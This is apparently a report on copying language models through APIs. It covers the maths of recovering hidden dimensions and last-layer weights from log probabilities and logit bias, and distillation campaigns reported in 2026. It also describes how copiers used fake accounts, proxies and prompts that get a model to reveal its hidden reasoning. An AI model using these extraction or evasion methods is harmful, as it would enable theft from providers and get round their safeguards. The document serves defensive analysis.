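# Preventing the copying of AI models through APIs while keeping evaluation and fine-tuning access

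## What an API exposes and what can be copied through it

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it requests and read its answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest language models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the hosted model and receive replies. Each reply reveals a little about the model, and with enough replies an outsider can compute some of its internal numbers or train a second model with similar abilities. The hosted model is called the source model and the imitation is called the copy. Researchers also call them victim and surrogate, or teacher and student.

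Providers want to prevent copying because they spent a great deal training the source model, while a copier pays only for the queries. But paying customers and outside testers send the same kinds of queries as copiers, so limiting what the API returns, or who may use it, also limits what those customers and testers can do.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and GPT-4 one of about 100,000, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Given a prompt p, the model's layers condense the whole text into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(p). The length h is the hidden dimension; in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it is 4,096. The last layer multiplies this vector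 by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score, or logit, per token:

z = W · g(p)

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Before the softmax, the software divides the logits by a number called the temperature. At a low temperature it picks the top token nearly every time, while raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

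Before answering, most leading models now write a reasoning trace in which they break the problem down and try approaches. They generate the trace token by token, just as they generate any other text. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response.

### What the API returns and accepts

At a minimum, an API returns text. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the chosen token and the most likely alternatives. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists a limit of 20 tokens at each position. A token's log probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the three-token example,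 the first two log probabilities, −0.41 and −1.41, differ by 1, as do the corresponding logits, 2 and 1.

The same reference page describes logit bias, a setting that lets the user add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Adding −100 bans a token, and adding 100 forces it. In the example, adding 2 to the third token's logit raises its probability from 9% to 42%, level with the first token.

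Some models don't offer these settings. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quoted an error message saying that the API does not support log probabilities with reasoning models, although one developer still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its newer interface, still lists log probabilities as an optional output.

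Reasoning traces have become harder to get. OpenAI does not return the raw trace, but customers can request a summary, and an encrypted version of the trace lets the model continue its earlier reasoning in a later request. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. A separate model writes the summary, many recent models omit it unless the customer asks for it, and no setting returns the raw trace. Both companies charge for the full hidden trace. On several Claude models, requests that try to get the internal reasoning included in the answer may be refused.

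An API may also accept training data. In a fine-tuning job, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains an existing model further on them, and the customer queries the result. The provider usually keeps the weights, the numbers set in training. OpenAI's documentation index lists fine-tuning and evaluation alongside text generation as ordinary uses of its API. OpenAI also lets customers store outputs for its distillation product. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is therefore a standard technique that a provider may sell. It is unauthorised when the owner of the source model forbids it.

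### Parameter extraction and distillation

In parameter extraction, the copier treats the API's answers as equations and solves them for the model's actual weights or dimensions. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models this way for under $20. That layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, it is a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 131 million parameters, or about 2% of the total.

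Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The copier gathers as many queries as the query budget allows, sends each one to the source model and keeps the response. The copier then trains a smaller model on the pairs of queries and responses. The copy can have a different internal design from the source model, and plain text is enough to train it.

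Weight extraction and distillation call for different defences. A provider can block known methods of extracting weights by removing log probabilities or logit bias from the API, and most customers won't notice. Distillation uses the model's answers, which the provider can't remove because customers are paying for them.

Theft of the weight files often goes by a similar name to copying through an API, but it is a matter of ordinary computer security. An intruder or an insider takes the model itself from the provider's computers and gets everything. Queries alone cannot achieve quite as much, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains. In a common type of network, multiplying all the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights leading out by the same number changes no output. Many sets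 of weights therefore produce identical answers, and an outsider can at best find one of these sets.

Training data extraction is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to reveal the documents or records it learned from. This data may belong to third parties. Copying some older types of model also exposes training data, because these models store training examples as part of their parameters.

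### Capability and fidelity

How good a copy is depends on what one wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues separate two goals, which they call accuracy and fidelity; for language models, which do many tasks, capability is the more usual word for the first. Over a set of questions x:

- capability is the share on which copy(x) is the correct answer;
- fidelity is the share on which copy(x) matches source(x).

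Fidelity and capability conflict whenever the source model makes mistakes. If the source model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a perfectly faithful copy repeats its 20 errors and scores 100% on fidelity but 80% on capability. A copy that answers every question correctly scores 100% on capability but agrees with the source model on only 80 questions.

With free text the gap can be much wider, because two answers may reach the same result in quite different words. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by six methods, using 1,000 queries each. A method called Model Leeching produced a copy that averaged 61.05% on six standard tests, within a tenth of a point of the best. Its fidelity was the worst of the six by a wide margin: 0.073 on a text-similarity measure on which the most faithful copy scored 0.349. That most faithful copy managed only 59.10%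 on the tests. The likely reason is that Model Leeching keeps just the parsed answer from each response and throws away the wording around it. (The accuracy figures do not measure what the copier gained from the queries, since every copy began as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already competent.)

Someone who wants a cheap substitute for the source model needs its capability but not its mistakes. Fidelity matters to someone preparing to attack the source model. In what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance, the attacker searches the copy, whose inner workings they can inspect, for inputs that make it fail. The more faithful the copy, the more of those inputs work on the original. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a cleverhans blog post about the same research, makes the point that an attacker has to settle the goal before choosing a method. A defender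 also has to decide which goal to guard against, because a measure that makes copies less faithful may leave them just as useful.

### From prediction APIs to language models

The modern study of the problem begins with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Amazon, BigML and others then let customers upload data, train a simple predictive model and query it for predictions. BigML and Google also let a model's owner charge other people for those predictions. Along with each predicted label, such as "will repay" or "will default", the services returned a precise confidence value. For logistic regression, a common model of that kind, the confidence value for an input x with d features is

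P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Taking the logarithm of P/(1−P) gives w·x + β, which is linear in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights in w and the constant β). An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs gets d + 1 linear equations and can almost always solve them to recover the entire model.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this and related attacks on models that they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that classified digits. On BigML, copying a decision tree, which requires a different attack, took 1,150 queries for one data set and 4,013 for another. All these copies matched the originals on every input tested. When a model returned only the label, the researchers could still build copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times more queries. For later models too,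 withholding information has largely made copying harder without preventing it.

Research then split between capability and fidelity. On the capability side, Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on 1 billion proprietary images, using part of a public set of 1.3 million images as queries. On the fidelity side, they computed the weights of small two-layer networks directly from the outputs, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended that approach to deeper networks. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that copying some networks exactly requires an astronomical number of queries, because a network can output zero everywhere except in a tiny region that the attacker has to find by search. If ten features matter and each has 256 possible values, the search takes 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴.

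The exact methods are hard to apply to large language models for more practical reasons. They change the input by minute amounts and measure how the output shifts, but tokens are discrete and cannot be changed that way. Carlini and colleagues add that production models are far larger, contain components the older attacks cannot handle and return numbers of limited precision. As a result, known attacks have extracted only a small part of such models' parameters. These obstacles did not stop distillation. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, trace its use from copying text classifiers to copying general abilities and specialist knowledge, and by 2026 Anthropic was reporting large distillation campaigns against its own models.

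### Who else needs the API

Most of the traffic a defence affects comes from people who aren't trying to copy the model. Customers who build products need full-quality answers at a steady speed. Some also use log probabilities to estimate a model's confidence in a classification, or logit bias to keep certain words out of its answers. Fine-tuning customers need to upload their own data and then query the tuned model heavily to check whether the training worked.

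Independent evaluators measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so they need access to the same model the public uses. If the provider alters the answers or sends requests to a weaker model without telling them, they end up measuring a different system. Evaluators also use scripts to send thousands of questions, often several times each.

Safety researchers ask for the most access. They send prompts that look hostile, and they want the reasoning trace to check whether an answer follows from it. Log probabilities let them measure rare behaviour with far fewer requests. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, measuring that rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of requests, but a log probability can show it in one, provided the API returns the log probability for that word.

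An evaluator and a copier, using separate accounts, can send the same request to the same model with the same settings: "A shop sells pens at 3 for $2. How much do 18 pens cost? Show your working and put the final answer on the last line." The evaluator's script compares the last line of the reply with an answer key ($12) and records a pass, while the copier's script saves the whole reply as a training example. The two uses differ only in what happens after the reply leaves the provider's servers. The example is realistic, since the query pool that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used for their copies includes questions from GSM8K and MMLU, public test sets of school mathematics and general knowledge that evaluators also use.

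Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, makes the same observation about real traffic. It gives a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, concedes that the prompt "may seem benign on its own", and says that the pattern of use marks distillation. Filters for other kinds of misuse face a milder form of this difficulty. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 warns that the company's cybersecurity and biology safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work, since attack and defence can look alike at first. In those cases the content of a longer exchange may show which it is, whereas a copier's questions can remain innocent throughout.

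Each feature of an API therefore has its own users and its own leak:

| API feature | Who needs it | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Everyone | Training examples for distillation |
| Log probabilities | Evaluators and safety researchers; customers who need a measure of confidence | Differences between logits, which help in computing last-layer parameters; a richer training signal than text alone |
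| Logit bias | Customers who ban or force words; researchers who probe unlikely answers | Scores of tokens that the API would otherwise not list, when combined with log probabilities |
| Reasoning trace, full or summarised | Safety researchers and evaluators; developers looking for the cause of an error | Worked solutions to train on, with less detail in a summary |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Customers with specialised data or tasks; researchers who study how training changes behaviour | Answers from the tuned model; possibly also hidden reasoning, if the training weakens the refusals that protect it |

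## Assessing who copies models and how they gain access

To choose among defences, a provider needs to know who is likely to copy its model, how many queries they will send and what kind of account they will use. Most of the public evidence comes from providers. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published reports of copying campaigns, and US security agencies added their own. All except Google's accuse Chinese AI companies, some of which cannot buy access directly. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

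### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps. Moonshot collected answers on coding, data analysis, computer use and images, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's campaign was small, but a small campaign can still produce valuable training data. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring scheme. Each grade contains hardly any text, but it can be used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically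 sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a provider needs its defences in place on the day of release.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives totals for five of them:

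| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
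| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | New answers to its own users' past sessions |

The load on each account varied widely. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary customers send more than that, so a cap on each account's usage would have caught Alibaba but missed Moonshot.

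OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a smaller operation with a narrower aim. The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers, and they got the model to reproduce it in readable form without breaking the encryption. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed a trickle of activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. In November, OpenAI said it was still banning linked accounts, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

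Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, by contrast attributes attempts to copy Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world, and names none of them. In one campaign, someone sent over 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's own language, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time. It also warns smaller providers that a competitor might try to copy a specialised model, such as one tuned for financial analysis.

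These quieter copiers are probably undercounted. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable it found and are not typical of misuse. Many of the signs that expose the Chinese campaigns come from their efforts to evade Anthropic's regional ban. A company in a permitted country can open an account in its own name and pay with its own card, and it may not need many queries.

### Who can check the attribution

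Anthropic says it attributes these campaigns with high confidence. In February it relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced this data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's public product roadmap. Outsiders can look up the roadmap and the profiles, but they can't confirm the attribution without the logs, which only Anthropic has.

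Anthropic could publish more. For a network of fake dating apps in its September report, it lists web domains and a network address that other investigators can look up, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. OpenAI has published even less. It links a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but as Johnson points out, it cites no technical evidence for this, and it is not sure that all the activity was connected. OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons. That is fair, since copiers who learn which traces exposed the operation can hide them next time, but withholding the details means that readers have to take the company's word.

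The totals also include traffic that was not training data for a copy. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days were for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. Companies also share resale networks, which makes traffic harder to attribute. Some of Alibaba's accounts, for example, carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. CyberScoop reported an earlier Anthropic figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. The September figures show far more exchanges and, where account numbers are available, far fewer accounts. The two counts may cover different periods or define an account differently, but nobody outside Anthropic can reconcile them.

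Logs show who sent the requests, but not necessarily how they used the answers. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train three generations of Qwen. It may have learned this from the prompts, since Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal systems for model development, and SenseTime, another of the seven companies, had Claude write its distillation pipeline. Anthropic does not say that this was its source. Determining whether a finished model carries traces of its source requires tests on the model itself.

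Some of the evidence comes from more than one source. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe people linked to Moonshot using much the same method to recover hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. The researchers' report supports the claim that the method worked but doesn't show who used it. Just Security quotes a disclosure to a US House committee in which OpenAI accuses DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs and hiding their access behind third-party routers. This fits Anthropic's account of DeepSeek.

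The US government has repeated and widened the accusations. In April, a White House memorandum, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), blamed industrial-scale campaigns on foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese firms. Outsiders cannot tell how much the government relied on its own intelligence rather than the companies' logs, so its agreement with the companies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

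### Testing the advisory against release dates

The US government's most detailed statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also lists the source models that each company allegedly used, which outsiders can partly check because release dates are public.

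The agencies' list of source models for DeepSeek includes some that came out too late to have helped train the original R1 or V3. According to the agencies, DeepSeek drew on 12 source models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Even the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, a month after R1.

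The most likely explanation is that the agencies use "R1" and "V3" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until that December, and it could have trained the later ones on outputs from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. But then the agencies' end date of mid-2025 is wrong. It also matters which version they mean, because they use the distillation claim to call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, and that figure is for the original V3.

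The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, a later version of M2 could explain this. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so its inclusion isn't evidence of copying through an API. Other entries don't have these problems. The agencies date StepFun's campaign to late 2025 and early 2026, and the newest source model they name for it, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025.

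The most contested claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply by a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, to an earlier version of the claim. Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This timing is evidence against K3 having been built mainly from Fable's answers. Moonshot could still have made smaller use of them, because a company can start collecting answers within a day, as MiniMax did, and add them in the last stage of training.

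Anthropic's account gives the agencies little support on this point. In its September report, Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, which appears to be Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic describes in detail, the vast majority of requests went to Opus, an older line of models. The advisory is therefore more useful for understanding how copiers get access than for identifying which model was copied from which.

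### How the accused and their critics reply

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. After the advisory appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance, and the ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry went further, threatening countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and suppressing competition.

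Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. The post by Xian, an employee, addressed only the dates.

Several independent AI experts whom Shen quotes also criticized the charges against K3, calling them "political" and "reckless" and complaining that officials had offered no evidence. They argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so using it is not theft of intellectual property. That argument concerns legal remedies, and a provider can forbid copying in its terms of service even if the experts are right.

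The accusers have something to gain. In the same post that disclosed the February campaigns, Anthropic argued for restricting China's access to advanced chips, and said that distillation makes Chinese companies' progress look more independent than it is. 新智元 reports that OpenAI accompanied its November disclosure with a call for Congress to legislate and to tighten export controls. Such controls would hold back both companies' competitors. These interests are a good reason to want an outside audit of the logs, but they are not evidence that the logs are false. The replies to the accusations mostly defend distillation as a technique or dispute what went into a particular model, and contain little about the fake accounts.

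A provider can plan its defences without settling much of this dispute. Whether Moonshot or somebody else ran a given cluster of accounts matters a great deal for sanctions and lawsuits, but less for deciding which access routes to watch.

### The routes a provider has to cover

A provider sees the most through its own API, where it has the prompts, payment details and network addresses and can refuse an account at sign-up. Copiers respond with false identities, disposable email addresses, stolen cards and home internet connections that make their traffic look local. Anthropic found that they most often exploited the sign-up routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It tightened verification for all three, so honest students and researchers now face the same checks.

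Some copiers use API keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. The account is genuine and has an ordinary history, and if the provider blocks it, the victim loses service.

Cloud platforms sell the same models through their own accounts, so the model company may know less about the customer. Some services also promise zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps the prompts and answers after processing them, which businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want. But in a biology case from its September report, Anthropic found a platform in an unsupported region using such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days, and users continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records,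 because a campaign spread across all of them may look unremarkable to each.

Resellers carry much of the reported traffic. A proxy service, or "transfer station", opens accounts in bulk, sends its customers' requests through them and replaces each account that the provider bans. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Copiers can also use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, according to CyberInsider's summary of the advisory. Banning single accounts therefore achieves little, and Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to the organisation behind it. When it succeeds, the network's other customers lose access too. One relay that Anthropic examined served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was using Claude to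 draft a grant application. A provider that cut off every intermediary would also lose the developers who use lawful aggregators, which offer a single connection to many companies' models.

A monthly subscription has a fixed price, so copiers who use it heavily pay less per answer than they would through the API. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to look for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start. Each check will also flag some legitimate customers who use the service heavily.

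A copier can also collect training data by sending its own customers' requests to another company's model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi later replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude. The forwarded requests included live passwords, company documents and police surveillance data, which the customers probably did not know they were sending to an American company. The provider has difficulty distinguishing such prompts from ordinary use because they come from real work.

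Conversation logs are the hardest route to close because the copier never has to contact the provider. Some proxy services and other intermediaries save their users' exchanges and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and apparently exists to collect exchanges. The requests in a purchased log may have come from an ordinary user months earlier, and checking that user would not have revealed the copier. The provider can only act beforehand, through its contracts with intermediaries and by limiting what each answer contains.

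## Closing the leak of model parameters through token probabilities

Early in 2024, two research groups independently found that part of a model's weights can be recovered by combining two ordinary API settings, log probabilities and logit bias. Carlini and colleagues, working with OpenAI's permission, computed the last layer of two of its models and found the hidden dimension of three more. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Nobody had extracted precise information about the weights of a commercial language model before. OpenAI has since made the leak much more expensive to exploit. But customers use both settings, so every way of closing the leak makes the API less useful to them.

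### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

A model computes its logits by multiplying the last-layer matrix W by the hidden vector g(p). That vector has only h entries, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

A toy model shows the effect. Suppose it has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The logits are:

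| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who sees only this table can work out that column C equals column B minus column A. The column for any further prompt would also be a mixture of A and B, because two numbers determine each column. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, the same as the hidden dimension.

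For n prompts and a model of any size, the table of logits is

Q = W · H

where H holds the n hidden vectors side by side. H has only h rows, so the rank of Q cannot exceed h. With more than h varied prompts, it almost always equals h.

Computers round their numbers, so in practice no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that splits a table into independent patterns and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The singular values of the toy table are 8.95, 3.99 and 0, though with rounding the last would be tiny instead of zero. The attacker sorts the values and looks for the sharpest drop between neighbors.

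This method found the hidden dimension to within 1 for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which it found 757 dimensions instead of 768. At its usual numerical precision, the model uses only 757 independent directions, and the other 11 show up only in a more precise calculation.

Companies keep the hidden dimension secret because it often indicates a model's total size. The same data can also reveal whether a model normalises its hidden vector with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm centres the vector's entries on zero, rescales them and adds a fixed offset, while RMSNorm skips the centring. If the attacker subtracts the average logit vector from every column, the offset disappears, and the measured dimension falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this fall in ada and babbage, the two OpenAI models whose last layers they extracted.

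### Recovering the last layer

SVD factors the table as Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. Carlini and colleagues prove that U · Σ equals W · G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. The attacker therefore gets the whole last layer, multiplied by G.

The toy model allows a shortcut that has the same result. Take columns A and B as the extracted layer. Its rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which is what one gets by multiplying the true W by

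G = [1 3; 2 1]

The numbers look nothing like the original rows, but the relations between tokens stay the same. For example, the third row is the sum of the first two in both versions.

More queries would not identify G completely. In a simplified model without normalisation, a last layer W · G combined with hidden vectors G⁻¹ · g(p) gives exactly the same logits as the original, because G and G⁻¹ cancel. Normalisation rules out some choices of G but not rotations, so exact recovery is impossible even for realistic models. The missing part is small, however, because G has about 1 million numbers, or 2% of the roughly 51 million in a last layer with 1,024 dimensions and 50,000 tokens.

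To test the result, the researchers found the G that best aligned the extracted layer with the true one and measured the remaining error. On the open models, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. On ada and babbage it was 0.0005 and 0.0007.

### Reading logits from five log probabilities

No production API returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to as many as 300 tokens, which could bring any token into the top five.

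Suppose the most likely token, R, has a logit of 10, and the attacker wants the logit of an unlikely token, i, which is −3. The attacker adds a bias B of 20 to token i, which raises its logit to 17. The API now returns about −0.001 as the log probability of i and −7.001 as that of R. The bias has changed every probability, but within one reply the API subtracts the same quantity from every logit, so the difference between the two tokens is still reliable:

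zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B = −0.001 + 7.001 − 20 = −13

In this notation, z is a logit and y is a log probability. The answer is correct because −3 minus 10 is −13. With five visible tokens, the attacker uses one as the reference and gets a logit for each of the other four. The attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, then repeats the process with another prompt. This recovers the logits for each prompt except for one unknown constant added to all of them, which does not affect the probabilities.

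This is enough to check the published cost. For ada, the attacker needs about 1,024 prompts and about 50,000 logits for each, at four logits per query:

1,024 × 50,000 / 4 ≈ 13 million queries

That fits the bound of 20 million that Carlini and colleagues report. Their price of $4 comes to about 30 cents per million queries, which is plausible because a query and its reply can be one token each. Finding only the dimension takes fewer queries, since the attacker needs slightly more than h tokens per prompt instead of the whole vocabulary.

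| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Queries for the last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | See note | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

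(Note: Carlini and colleagues give under 4 million queries for babbage-002, which looks like a misprint for 40 million. The calculation above gives 39 million for its 101,281 tokens.)

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions but asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, in order to protect the weights.

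Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured dimension. For example, 504 faulty outputs would raise it from 4,096 to 4,600. From the guessed dimension, they inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. Both figures are reasonable guesses, but the data establish only that the dimension is at most about 4,650.

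### When the API shows less

A provider might hope to stop the attack by showing fewer log probabilities, or none. Carlini and colleagues tested six variants and measured how many binary digits of each logit they recovered correctly:

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | Compare four tokens with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
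| Top five log probabilities | Solve equations for all five tokens | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top log probability | Lower one token's logit by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only | Search for one logit at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only | Search for many logits at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Chosen token only | The same, with biases that make each token about equally likely | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Solving for all five tokens should in theory beat the reference method, but rounding errors forced the researchers to repeat queries.

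If the API returns only the top token's log probability, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1. This makes the top token slightly more likely, and the attacker can calculate the other token's probability from the size of the change. For most tokens the change is tiny, so the estimate is imprecise.

When the API returns no log probabilities, the attacker sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and raises the bias on a chosen token until the model picks it. The smallest bias that works equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. A binary search finds it quickly by trying 50, then 25 or 75, and so on. Adjusting up to 300 tokens in the same request extracts more information from each reply. Carlini and colleagues calculate a theoretical minimum of about 3 queries per logit for this kind of search at 18 bits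 of precision, so their best method has little room for improvement.

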